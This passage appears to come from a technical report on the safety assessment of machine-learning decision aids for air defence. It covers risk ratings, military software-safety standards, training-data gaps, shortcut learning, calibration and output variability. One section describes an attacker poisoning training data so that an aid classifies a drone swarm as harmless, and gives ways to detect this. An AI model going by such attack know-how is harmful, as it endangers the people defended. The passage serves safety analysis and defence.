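The defenders have used the same number of interceptors, but 2.6 times as many missiles get through. Fewer would get through if each aid picked two missiles at random. Any given missile would then have a 0.6 chance of surviving each aid's shots and a 0.36 chance of surviving both, so 1.44 would get through on average. Two aids trained on the same data are especially likely to choose the same targets. An alarm that sounds only when the aids disagree would not catch this, and a crew might take the agreement as a sign that the choice is right.

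The fault tree also leaves a large gap by treating a successful enemy attack as the only mishap, although friendly fighters are flying over a base defended by Patriot. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 was in much the same position. The team's general list of concerns includes "mistaking a friendly aircraft for a threat", but this tree has no branch for it. A builder would need a second tree that begins with a friendly aircraft being hit.

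### How far to trust the ratings

The team rated each failure mode on five levels of likelihood, from low to high, and five levels of impact, from negligible to critical. Each combination of likelihood and impact corresponded to a low, moderate or high risk. Of the 41 entries they rated, ten were general computer hazards, such as power loss, and 31 came from the scenarios. Fifteen were high risk, including corrupt data, a crew that fails to decide in time, a learned component that relies on meaningless patterns, and four of the seven airfield failure modes.

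The team's detailed text and summary table each have 15 high risks, but the two lists differ. Mishandling a misfire is a high risk in the text but a moderate one in the table. A late recommendation from the aid is a low risk in the text, but the table lists it under both low and high.

Cruz and colleagues say they could not quantify the risks of systems that did not yet exist, so they rated them from experience. That is reasonable early in a project, but the ratings still have to be consistent. In the ballistic missile scenario, the aid's failure to update an urgent recommendation appears in two branches of the tree, rated as a low risk in one and a high risk in the other.

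Their reasons for the likelihood ratings explain much of the difference. For the low rating, they assumed that developers would program the aid to keep updating its advice, so they were rating the risk with the fix already in place. In the airfield scenario, they rated the strategic aid as highly likely to mishandle disagreement because nobody had programmed it to cope. Since this second rating assumes a design that has already failed, comparing it with the first does not show which problem deserves attention first. Rating every failure mode both before and after the proposed fix would solve this.

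The overall ratings have a similar weakness. The team says it averaged the risks in each scenario, and it rated the ballistic missile scenario moderate and the other two high. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the averages are about 2.1 for the ballistic missile scenario, 2.2 for the drone swarm and 2.6 for the airfield, so the drone swarm is also closer to moderate than to high. Averaging is a poor method anyway, because an analyst could lower the result by adding trivial hazards to the list without making the aid any safer.

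Some of the trouble comes from the team's use of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Risk Management Framework, which helps organisations protect information systems. The framework suits hazards such as intruders, weak passwords and lost data much better than it suits an aid that works exactly as built, receives correct data and still labels an airliner hostile, since no information has leaked or gone missing. The team also rated the impact of user error as minor "because the AI will be making the recommendations", although the mistaken reports aboard Vincennes contributed to 290 deaths.

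The report's conclusions contain further conflicts. On a single page, the team describes the risk from the airfield scenario first as low in likelihood and then as medium-high. The final risk chart also conflicts with the text, which gives all three main risks (distrust of the aid, poor training data and bias) a severity of 4, with likelihoods of 2, 3 and 4. The chart shows severities of 2, 3 and 4. The likeliest explanation is that somebody swapped the axes. One passage does call the impact of distrust minor, which would fit the chart, but the conclusions never describe poor training data as less than severe. The chart makes distrust look like a frequent but minor problem, while the text rates it as fairly unlikely but severe.

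A builder could therefore reuse the list of failure modes, with the missing branches added, but should start the ratings again.

### How the military standard decides how much work to do

Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a metal part will break, but they have no comparable way to estimate how often a new piece of software will be wrong. For software, the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, therefore replaces likelihood with control, meaning how much the software can do before a person or another safeguard can stop it.

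The analyst begins with a functional hazard analysis, considering each software function in turn and working out what would happen if it failed. The worst credible result determines the severity, which is catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. A death counts as catastrophic, so both a mistaken shot at an airliner and a missed missile can fall into this class. The analyst then assigns a software control category and reads the software criticality index off a matrix of severity and control. The index sets the level of rigour, which is the amount of analysis and testing the software needs. The table covers only catastrophic hazards.

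| Control category | What the software does | Criticality index | What engineers must analyse, besides testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
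| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone or something else to complete its command, or supplies safety-critical information, with independent safeguards in place | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4, influential | Supplies safety-related information for decisions, but no operator has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | Requirements and architecture |

A fifth category covers software with no effect on safety. Less severe hazards generally need less work. For example, an influential function whose failure could do only marginal harm needs safety testing but none of the analysis in the last column.

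The choice of category can save a developer a great deal of money and time. An aid with no electrical connection to the launcher might seem to belong in category 4, because it only offers advice that a person can accept or reject.

### Is an aid that only recommends merely "influential"?

There is a reasonable case that the standard should distinguish between an aid that shows an officer five options and one that launches the weapon itself. The first has less control over the weapon. The officer who fires has authority, training and legal responsibility, and may know things that the software does not, such as a late change to the flight plan. If the standard ignored this difference, developers would have little reason to keep a person in charge.

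But the category depends on what the information is for as well as on who presses the button. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, by three Navy engineers, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), says that category 3 is the safest one available when a failure could be catastrophic and the software supplies safety-critical information. A recommendation to fire at a particular track is surely safety-critical, so on this reading the aid would not be merely influential even if the crew had plenty of time.

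Category 3 also has to be justified, because it assumes independent safeguards that work. If the crew is the safeguard, it needs enough time to check the recommendation and information to check it against.

In the coastal radar example, the crew had about 61 seconds after detection to fire at the slower missile and 18 seconds to fire at the faster one. If the display takes five seconds, the limit in DIU's solicitation, that leaves about 56 and 13 seconds. If an operator then needs 20 seconds (an invented figure) to check a track's transponder reply, altitude and route, there is time to check a recommendation about the slower missile but not the faster one. For the faster missile, the crew can either approve the shot unchecked, which in effect leaves the decision to the aid, or hold fire and risk missing a threat.

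The software and its wiring are the same in both cases. An analyst could argue for category 3 against the slower missile, but against the faster one the operator must act at once on the information the aid shows, which is part of the description of category 2. The criticality index then rises from 2 to 1, so engineers must analyse the code. If the crew cannot intervene at all, category 1 is more accurate, although the index stays the same. A developer who wants category 3 could restrict the aid to threats slow enough to leave time for a check, or add a safeguard that works faster than a person.

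When a recommendation appears, operators may already have watched the track for minutes, or know that no friendly flights are due in the area. The time between recommendation and firing can then understate how well they can judge the recommendation, but the developer should have to demonstrate this in trials with operators under realistic pressure. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) warns that people who supervise automation are often ineffective because they come to depend on it, tire of its alarms or lose skills they no longer practise.

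Time is not much use without independent information. If the second screen draws on the same track as the aid, a wrong identity will appear on both. Independent information is also not enough by itself, as the altitude readings aboard Vincennes showed.

The crew may be a fair safeguard against mistaken shots but a very poor one against missed threats. They can question a wrong recommendation to fire, but nothing prompts them to look for a missile the aid fails to show. An analyst should therefore classify recommending shots and displaying threats separately instead of giving the whole aid one category.

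The strict reading puts some recommending aids at criticality index 1, where nobody knows how to properly do the work required by the standard for a learned component. This could keep a useful aid from crews who are struggling without it. It also gives developers a strong reason to describe the crew as a safeguard whether or not it can act as one. Classifying the aid as influential would remove the paperwork but wouldn't improve anyone's knowledge of how the aid behaves.

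### What has to change for learned software

One method of code analysis at index 1 is modified condition/decision coverage, in which engineers show that each condition in the code can change the result. Four tests are enough to show this for the invented rule for labelling a track hostile, which had three conditions: high speed, descent towards the defended area and no friendly reply. One test meets all three conditions and should return "hostile". Each of the other three leaves one condition unmet and should return something else.

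A neural network has few conditions of this kind. Its code does much the same multiplying and adding for every track, whatever the parameters are. Engineers could run every line of code with a handful of tracks and still not know which aircraft the network would classify as hostile. Nagy and colleagues conclude that developers probably cannot meet the full level of rigour for a learned function involved in a catastrophic hazard. They recommend giving such functions less control until better methods exist.

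Their paper uses a fictional system in which two robots deliver dangerous packages, and handing a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The team had finished the design but was still building the software. In this exercise, the existing functional hazard analysis worked well for identifying which functions matter to safety, because the consequences of a wrong answer do not depend on how the software produced it. The gaps appeared afterwards, when the analyst had to decide what to do about a learned function.

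Nagy and colleagues give a function one point if developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they used only a sample of the cases that could arise. Any function that scores above zero needs special treatment. The missile-range predictor built by Dantas, Geraldo and colleagues would score two, because it learned from simulated launches that covered only some of the possible combinations of height, speed and angle. A range table that engineers compiled by hand from a few simulations would also score two, although it involves no machine learning. That may be appropriate, since the table could be wrong for the same reasons.

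The developer must then justify using a learned function. For the range predictor, the reason might be that the full simulation is too slow to use during an engagement. If neither a person nor conventional software can check the function's output, the developer must explain why and document the function's weaknesses, where its training data came from and whether outsiders will review them. The range predictor's output can be checked, because a simple calculation of the interceptor's greatest possible reach would catch the largest overestimates.

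The remaining recommendations concern the subsystem hazard analysis, which covers how each part fails and how it affects the parts around it. For every message that reaches the learned component, the analyst asks what would happen if the message were corrupted, whether the training data would need examples of the fault, and whether developers could find or simulate enough realistic ones. These checks would help get equipment failures like those aboard Gettysburg into the training data. The analyst also checks whether the developers gathered and combined the training data in the same way as the data the component will receive in service.

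These questions are useful, but answering them does not prove that the component is safe. Kroll and Berzins explain that engineers normally verify software against a specification, which sets out what the software should do for each input or what method it must use. For a learned component, the intended behaviour is only implicit in the developers' choice of data set and training objective. Developers can check whether the component gives the right labels for tracks held back from training, but they have no complete statement of the right answer for every other track. Kroll and Berzins expect performance in service to be worse than in the laboratory.

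A partial solution is to specify limits on what the component may do, instead of its exact behaviour, and then show that anything it does within them is safe. For an air defence aid, one limit might rule out any recommendation to fire at an aircraft that sends a civilian code inside an air corridor. That limit would have applied to Flight 655, but also to Iranian military aircraft using the same codes and routes. Kroll and Berzins warn that such guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true.

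Risk ratings also need to allow for changing conditions. Berzins points out that risk analysis usually treats the probability of an unwanted event as constant, although an attack is much more likely in war than in peace. His team found no method that dealt with this. In peacetime, the hypothetical classifier that correctly identified 99% of both hostile and harmless tracks would raise 999 false alarms for every threat it missed. In a raid with equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, the two errors would be equally common, so a single likelihood for each mishap cannot describe both situations. Until a better method exists, analysts can at least rate each hazard separately for peacetime, alert and attack.

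Official guidance was incomplete in October 2023, when Green (2023) described it to a defence industry conference in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*. MIL-STD-882E, from 2012, had no guidance on machine learning. The Air Force had drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, with a covering letter that called the existing guidance on the subject "woefully lacking". The draft brought machine learning into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its criticality matrix for AI was unfinished. In August 2023, officials were still discussing whether to include items such as a data safety plan and a machine learning handbook.

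Nagy's work for the Navy's ordnance safety office produced more detailed material. Green describes 14 level-of-rigour tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The tasks that apply depend on how much confidence developers need in a function. They consist largely of questions and points to consider, so the result depends heavily on who judges the answers. If a contract cites only the 2012 standard, the builder and the buyer have to agree on such tasks themselves, preferably before the builder starts collecting training data.

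## Training data and simulated attacks

Gaps and mistakes in its training data can make a learned component unsafe before a crew switches it on. Air defence produces plenty of data about ordinary flights but very little about attacks, partly because of the secrecy and unsaved recordings that Johnson describes.

Exercises provide some real radar echoes, but usually from target drones or friendly jets standing in for the enemy. Simulation can provide any number of attacks, but only of kinds its programmers thought of. Data can be hard to get even for small drones that anyone can buy. *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*, a 2026 study of a short-range counter-drone radar design, relies on calculation and simulation, with no compatible recordings to check the results against.

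In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) list incomplete data, missing rare cases, bias, corruption and wrong labels among the root causes of unsafe recommendations. They also ask whether any criteria exist for how much training data is enough. The number of recordings alone can't show whether there is enough, since a million airliner tracks contain no examples of cruise missiles.

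### Missing cases

A learned component normally gives an answer for any input, however unlike its training data. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the result "knowledgeless, baseless guidance". The missile-range predictor built by Dantas and colleagues shows how this could happen. One of its two missiles is especially suited to ballistic targets, but the training data stopped at a target speed of 850 knots, or about 437 m/s. GAO puts a Scud's speed at almost 1,700 m/s. For a Scud, a random forest would return much the same range as for the fastest targets in its training data, because it can only average ranges from that data. A high-degree polynomial could return almost anything. Developers can prevent this error by recording the limits of each input in the training data and withholding predictions outside them.

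Gaps inside those limits are harder to spot. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured their effect on radar images taken from above of ground vehicles. Each network learned 40 types of civilian vehicle from 230 images per type. Networks trained at a single viewing angle scored 83–89% on held-out images from that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

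Adding training images from a missing angle for only some vehicle types could make networks worse at recognising the others from that angle. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on 30 types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on the other ten types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised those ten types just 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. They misidentified 89.5% of the images as one of the other 30 types. Shaya suggests that the networks had learned to associate the angle with those 30 types.

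The equivalent in air defence would be an aid trained on many recordings of low-flying friendly jets but none of a new cruise missile at that height. It might classify the missile as a friendly jet with high confidence. To test for this, developers can leave a whole weapon type out of training and check how the aid classifies it. In service, the aid could measure how far each track lies from the nearest training example and refer distant ones to the crew, much as Shaya proposes for viewing angles.

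According to Jatho and Kroll, a model trained on one kind of image distortion can match people on that distortion without improving on any other. Similarly, training examples with failed transponders might have helped with the jets near Gettysburg, but they would not necessarily prepare an aid for a lost data link.

### Wrong labels

People and programs can mislabel training examples. If developers had used the labels entered aboard Vincennes, Flight 655 would have gone into the training data as an F-14. Johnson and colleagues also mention "mis-associated" data, which could arise when tracking software attaches one aircraft's echoes to another's record.

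Even a low rate of wrong labels matters when attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose a set of 10,000 tracks contains 5 hostile ones, and labellers mark one harmless track in a thousand as hostile. The set then contains about 10 false examples of a hostile track and 5 true ones.

Test scores may not reveal labelling errors, because the people who labelled the training data often label the test data too. A model that repeats their mistakes then scores higher than one that avoids them. The first sign of the problem might be that the model, once in service, consistently misclassifies one kind of aircraft. Developers can ask two people to label a sample independently, using flight plans and crew reports as well as radar data, and count the disagreements. They can also check every hostile label by hand, since there are so few. Simulation has a clear advantage here, because the program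 that creates an object also supplies its label.

### Patterns that exist only in the data

MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, has been a standard test for more than 25 years, and networks now score about 99% on it. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, a network still scored 73.3%. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes this kind of result to how the images were collected, since backgrounds differed between vehicle types and so helped networks tell them apart.

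Shaya found the same shortcut in ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set covering 40 civilian types. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes in training and test | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

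In new scenes, the network did better without the background, which had become misleading. The ordinary test score did not reflect this. A developer of an air defence aid could run the same check by hiding the object and seeing whether the aid can still identify it.

Simulators can also create shortcuts. In *DroneShield-AI*, Bayizere (2026) trained a neural network to infer a simulated drone's intent from its flight path. The network was right 94.9% of the time, but a simple method using eight summary numbers reached 89.9%. For simulated swarms, a simple method scored 99.5% and the network scored 98.5%. Such high scores from so few numbers suggest that the simulator gave each behaviour an obvious pattern, which real pilots may not do. The networks coped better with added noise than the simple methods did.

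Bayizere's sound detector for drones scored 98.1% on real recordings, but four simple statistics were enough to score 93.3%, because the recordings with and without drones came from unrelated collections. An air defence developer could easily make the same mistake by combining real recordings of harmless aircraft with simulated attacks. The model could then score almost perfectly by distinguishing recordings from simulations, and it might label a real missile harmless because its echo resembles the recordings more than the simulations.

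Including simulated friendly aircraft in the training data would weaken this shortcut. *Distinguishing a Drone from Birds Based on Trajectory Movement and Deep Learning* describes a classifier trained on simulated paths for both drones and birds, although such a classifier may still learn quirks of the flight models. Developers can also train a simple program to separate simulated tracks from recorded ones. If it succeeds easily, the aid could be using the same difference.

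Simulation also allows checks that are impractical with real objects. *Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire* (2025) removed the propellers from simulated drones to test whether its network recognised spinning propellers or just the drone's shape. Accuracy did not fall, so the network was evidently relying on the body. It might therefore miss a drone with a different body.

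### From simulation to real sensors

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to simulate attacks. No test range can stage a raid by hundreds of missiles, and nobody can record a weapon that has never flown. Simulation can generate data for both, and as many examples of failed transponders as developers need. Whether it can also provide evidence that the finished aid is safe is a separate question. Its value for training depends on how much of what a model learns from simulated data carries over to data from a real sensor. Recent experiments on this transfer used ground vehicles, small drones and indoor objects, so they are only indirect evidence about missiles.

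Camus, Houssay and colleagues trained networks entirely on simulated radar images and tested them on 3,203 real images from MSTAR (*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, 2025). The French defence ministry funded the work. They used ordinary 3D models of the vehicles from the internet and did not tune them to match the test vehicles. One simulator identifies known reflecting shapes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo by formula. The other traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle. Networks trained with the shape-based simulator scored 80.6%, those trained with the ray tracer 86.4%, and those trained with both 87.9%.

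With the same vehicle models and training method, the choice of simulator therefore changed accuracy by almost six percentage points. Using two simulators is a sensible precaution, although here it raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over the better simulator alone. The team also varied the background, noise and vehicle position at random during training. Their networks had little chance to learn MSTAR's background shortcut, so 87.9% may be a better measure of vehicle recognition than the usual 99%. They report similar results on a second set of real measurements that they had not seen beforehand, but give no figures.

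Knowing the target well greatly improves accuracy. Camus and colleagues note that other researchers reached almost 95% on a different data set, whose simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones. Accuracy dropped to 66% in slightly less favourable conditions. Developers who have to guess the shape of an enemy missile are likely to face conditions more like the second case.

A few real recordings can help a great deal. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, created 20,000 artificial images and tested detectors on 3,000 real ones. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 on how well it found each drone and marked its position. For all but one family of detectors, training on the artificial images alone worked no better than training on 100 real images. Every detector did better when trained on the artificial images first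 and then on the 100 real ones than when trained on the real ones alone. The best detector trained on both scored 0.713.

Adding pictures of birds raised the best score to 0.723, but the team did not repeat the runs, so the increase could be due to chance. The test images also contained no birds, so the result doesn't show whether the extra pictures stopped the detector from mistaking birds for drones. The comparison of real and artificial images is more useful to a developer. It found that real drones had uneven heat patterns that the artificial ones largely lacked, and that real cameras adjusted contrast in ways the simulation did not copy.

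Matching simulated data to a real sensor may sometimes require very little recorded data. In *A Physics-Informed Digital Twin Framework for Calibrated Sim-to-Real FMCW Radar Occupancy Estimation* (2026), a model trained on unmodified simulation detected people poorly with a real indoor radar. After the researchers adjusted the simulated noise using ten seconds of unlabelled recordings from an empty room, accuracy reached about 97%. *RadarTwin* (2026) reports 95.3% accuracy in telling 12 real objects apart using features learned only from simulation, compared with 89.7% using the raw radar data. An air defence battery can record its own background noise without waiting for an attack, though jamming or bad weather could make those recordings unrepresentative.

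Even when a model is highly accurate, it can also be unclear what it is detecting. *Physics-Based Synthetic Training for Automatic Target Detection in Radar Imaging* found that some features learned from simulation carried over to three real radars, but that a target-like response did not always correspond to a distinct object. An aid that treated every such response as a track could assign interceptors to objects that do not exist. Accuracy figures are hard to compare across studies. *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive* notes that radar studies of drones and birds use different sensors, categories and ways of dividing the data.

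### Stolen and corrupted data

Stealing training data does not change how a model behaves, so a crew would see nothing unusual. But the thief could learn which weapons and tactics are missing from the data. Developers can check access logs for signs of theft and limit the loss by giving each team only the data it needs. Johnson describes a proposed Navy library that would index and validate data sets and control access to them without storing them. This would make it easier to find out who had used a data set, but the index would also be valuable to a thief.

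An attacker who corrupts the data may want the model to fail on only one kind of object, as in Cruz and colleagues' scenario of a drone swarm that the aid has learned to classify as harmless. Overall accuracy could stay normal, so developers need to check results for each type of object separately. They can also retrain the model without each supplier's data in turn and investigate any sharp change in its answers about one type. A test set from an independent source, under separate control, makes it harder for one attacker to corrupt both the training and test data.

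Digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file, show whether a radar recording has changed since its code was calculated. They do not protect against an enemy who deliberately behaved misleadingly in front of the radar, because the recording of that behaviour would be unaltered.

### Rare threats and false alerts

Developers usually train a program to reduce its total number of errors, which favours accuracy in common situations. In the hypothetical set of 10,000 tracks with 5 hostile ones, a program that labelled every track harmless would be right 99.95% of the time but miss every attack. Developers should therefore report missed threats and false alarms separately.

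False alerts can outnumber correct ones even with a much better classifier than the one in the earlier peacetime example. Suppose it still catches 99% of hostile tracks but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, a tenth of the earlier rate. Among the 10,000 tracks it raises:

5 × 0.99 ≈ 5 correct alerts

9,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false alerts

The crew gets about 15 alerts, of which about 5 are right. These alerts help the crew decide where to look, because they narrow 10,000 tracks to about 15 and seldom leave out a threat. But it would be reckless to fire on such an alert alone.

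Test sets can hide this problem. Bayizere tested a detector for dr radio signals on 1,776 short recording segments with a drone and 384 without. It missed 13 drones and raised 14 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alerts were correct. But over 80% of the test segments contained a drone. If only one segment in a thousand did, the same error rates would mean that only about one alert in 38 was correct.

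Developers often deal with rare threats by adding hostile examples or by penalising missed threats more heavily during training. Both can help the model recognise attacks, but they also change what its confidence scores mean.

### What a displayed 95% means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answer is right. Of all the tracks that an aid displays as 95% likely to be hostile, 95% should be hostile. To check this, developers group test tracks by displayed score and compare the score with the share of tracks in each group that are hostile. They need many hostile tracks recorded in realistic conditions, which they lack.

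Calibration can also fail when the mix of tracks changes. If hostile and harmless tracks each look the same as before and only their proportions differ, the correct odds are:

odds in service = displayed odds × (hostile ÷ harmless in service) ÷ (hostile ÷ harmless in training)

Suppose developers calibrated an aid on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks. In that data, a displayed 95% probability that a track is hostile means odds of 19 to 1. In traffic where 5 of every 10,000 tracks are hostile, the odds fall to 19 × 5 ÷ 9,995, or about 0.0095 to 1. Only about one in a hundred tracks marked "95%" would then be hostile, so the display could lead operators to fire on harmless tracks.

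An aid calibrated on that peacetime traffic would instead underestimate the chance that a track is hostile if it were used in a raid with equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks. A track displayed as 5% likely to be hostile would actually be 99% likely to be hostile, and a crew that trusted the display would probably let it through.

The aid could have separate settings for peacetime, alert and attack, each with its own correction. But somebody would have to choose the right setting before the mix was known, and combat changes more than the proportions. Friendly jets may fly lower and faster than usual, or return with damaged transponders. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) discusses methods for choosing a model by its performance under the worst plausible mix. Such a model may do slightly worse in the expected conditions, but that seems acceptable when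 nobody knows what the next attack will look like.

A score can also cause errors when another program uses it incorrectly. Each detector in Bayizere's system gave a confidence score for its own answer. When all three correctly answered that no drone was present, the software combining them treated their confidence as evidence of a drone and produced a threat score of 0.68, in the second-highest of five alert levels. Bayizere found the fault by running the detectors on background noise, and corrected it.

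Recalibration does little for objects unlike anything in the training data. Classifiers tend to be least confident near the boundary between two categories, which is reasonable where there are many examples of both. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that in regions without examples, the position of the boundary depends on the model's built-in assumptions, so distance from it means very little. A new type of missile could fall far on the harmless side and receive a very confident score.

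They recommend sending unusual combinations of features to a person regardless of the score. A crew facing the faster missile in the coastal radar example might have no time to examine these combinations, so a system that declines to answer is less safe in air defence than in many other fields.

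## Why the same situation can produce different outputs

People often call learning systems non-deterministic, meaning that they can give different outputs for what the user takes to be the same situation. Johnson's *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (2022) lists "Non-Deterministic" first among the characteristics of machine learning systems, explaining that a trained system draws inferences from live data, which "leads to variability in results". But changing data produce changing results in any software, including a hand-compiled range table.

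A model whose parameters are frozen is a fixed function. A neural network that classifies tracks, for example, multiplies and adds its inputs and parameters in a set pattern, so it gives the same answer whenever the inputs, the parameters and the rounding of each sum are the same. If the answer varies, at least one of these has changed, or someone has deliberately added randomness after the network's calculation. Engineers need to know which happened, because the remedies differ.

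The most obvious cause is a change in the parameters, since a component that keeps learning in service can produce different outputs from one day to the next. Freezing the parameters removes this cause, but the model then can't adjust to a new threat until developers retrain it, and the retrained version may produce different outputs from the old one.

### Two versions with the same score

Developers usually start a network's parameters at random values and show it the training examples in random order. Different random choices can lead to different final parameters, even with identical data.

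Suppose two versions of a classifier label the same 10,000 test tracks as hostile or harmless, each with 98% accuracy (the figures are invented). Each version then mislabels 200 tracks. Because there are only two labels, the versions agree on every track they both mislabel and disagree on every track that only one mislabels. They therefore disagree on 400 tracks minus twice the number they both mislabel.

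| Tracks both versions get wrong | Tracks on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 (4%) |
| 4, as expected if errors are independent | 392 |
| 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 0 |

Two versions of a model can be equally accurate overall, but the new one might misclassify an airliner that the old one classified correctly. A test report that gave only accuracy would not show this difference. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that when models disagree in this way, it is unclear what people should do if they can take only one action, as when a crew must decide whether to fire.

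Actual disagreement is usually below the ceiling. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites a mathematical result that the expected disagreement between two versions of a well-calibrated model roughly equals their error rate. For the hypothetical classifier, this would be 2%, or 200 tracks. The researchers trained 1,500 medical image classifiers in groups of 50, and the models in each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. With 50 models there are more chances for one to disagree, and the share of cases on which a group was not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound. In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two models from the best in their group, so accuracy gave developers little reason to prefer one version.

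Models can disagree more when their training data also change. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained small networks on random resamples of nine chemistry data sets. Between two retrainings, accuracy differed by an average of only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but 8.0% to 21.8% of individual predictions changed. These networks were only 72% to 87% accurate, so they could disagree on more predictions than the hypothetical classifier could. However, they each learned from 304 to 4,658 examples, and an air defence developer could easily have fewer recorded attacks.

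Johnson's slides include an example closer to air defence, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that tested three types of model on predicting whether a ship with a laser would beat a simulated drone swarm. The models were right in 60, 61 and 57 of 69 cases. The first model wrongly predicted a win only once, while the second did so three times. With so few cases, that difference could be chance. If it were real, a captain would probably prefer the first model, despite its slightly lower score.

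Developers can remove the random choices by fixing them in advance. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) eliminated disagreement on an ordinary processor this way, but differences remained on other hardware. *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) reports that Morin and Willetts attributed about 74% of the variation in accuracy between their models to arithmetic on graphics processors, the chips commonly used for training. Methods for repeatable training on these chips now exist, so an auditor can rebuild exactly the same model. However, the starting values are still arbitrary, and even when they are fixed, the model's answers can still change if the training data change.

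Combining networks trained on different resamples makes predictions change less when the data changes. Prastalo and Jablonka found that it cut changed predictions by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy, but it required several times as much training. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports 4,517 tests of a procedure for reconciling two models, which eliminated disagreement in nearly all cases. Models that agree can still be wrong, and Lockfisch and colleagues found cases that all 50 models in a group misclassified.

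A developer about to release an update can find errors by looking at where the old and new versions disagree. They differ on about 200 test tracks, which is few enough to check by hand, and at least one version is wrong on each.

### Rounding and a busy processor

Computers round after each step of a sum, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap.

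Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the chip and how much other work it is doing. A language model server handles several requests together in a batch, and its method of calculation depends on the batch. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason nearly all language model services give varying answers, and said that ordinary processors have the same problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). An aid could therefore respond to the same request with one plan in a quiet test and another during a raid.

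Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The models always chose the most likely next word, with no random sampling. One model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems still varied, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. It was a reasoning model, which writes out long workings before it answers, so a small early difference can grow. In one case the two most likely words had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, close enough for rounding to change the choice. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

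Average accuracy can hide the effect of load. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two models answer 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load. The first model changed its final answer on 33 problems and its wording on 790, yet its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The second changed its final answer on 16 problems and its wording on 484. A change of wording may be harmless in a maths answer, but not in a course of action if one draft mentions a friendly aircraft and the other leaves it out.

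Engineers can remove this variation by making each calculation independent of the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem" and reports that Thinking Machines obtained 1,000 identical outputs from one model with about 61.5% overhead, which another team later reduced to about 34%. The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the load. Xin and colleagues found that the repeatable modes built into two widely used server programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal to produce each piece of text, though the highest figures came from overloaded servers. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

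In a hypothetical example, a draft course of action normally takes four seconds. It would take 4.2 to 4.7 seconds with the new method and 7 to 41 seconds with the built-in modes, so only the new method would meet DIU's five-second limit. Another option is to pad batches to a fixed shape, which *CoRun* (2026) reports gives 15% to 324% more throughput than making every calculation independent of the batch. Running requests that must be repeatable on a separate server may also help, since *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one such request to a shared batch could cut throughput for the whole batch by 56%.

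None of this makes outputs identical everywhere. The guarantee in *Detent* covers one model, one hardware configuration and one group of settings, so a ship with newer processors could still get different text. *Vosti* (2026) adds that even with repeatable arithmetic, outputs can differ if the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results supplies a different input.

The remedy should need much less extra computation for a small track classifier than for a language model. Developers could run the classifier in 32-bit arithmetic on its own processor and always give it the same number of tracks at a time, adding blank ones when there are too few.

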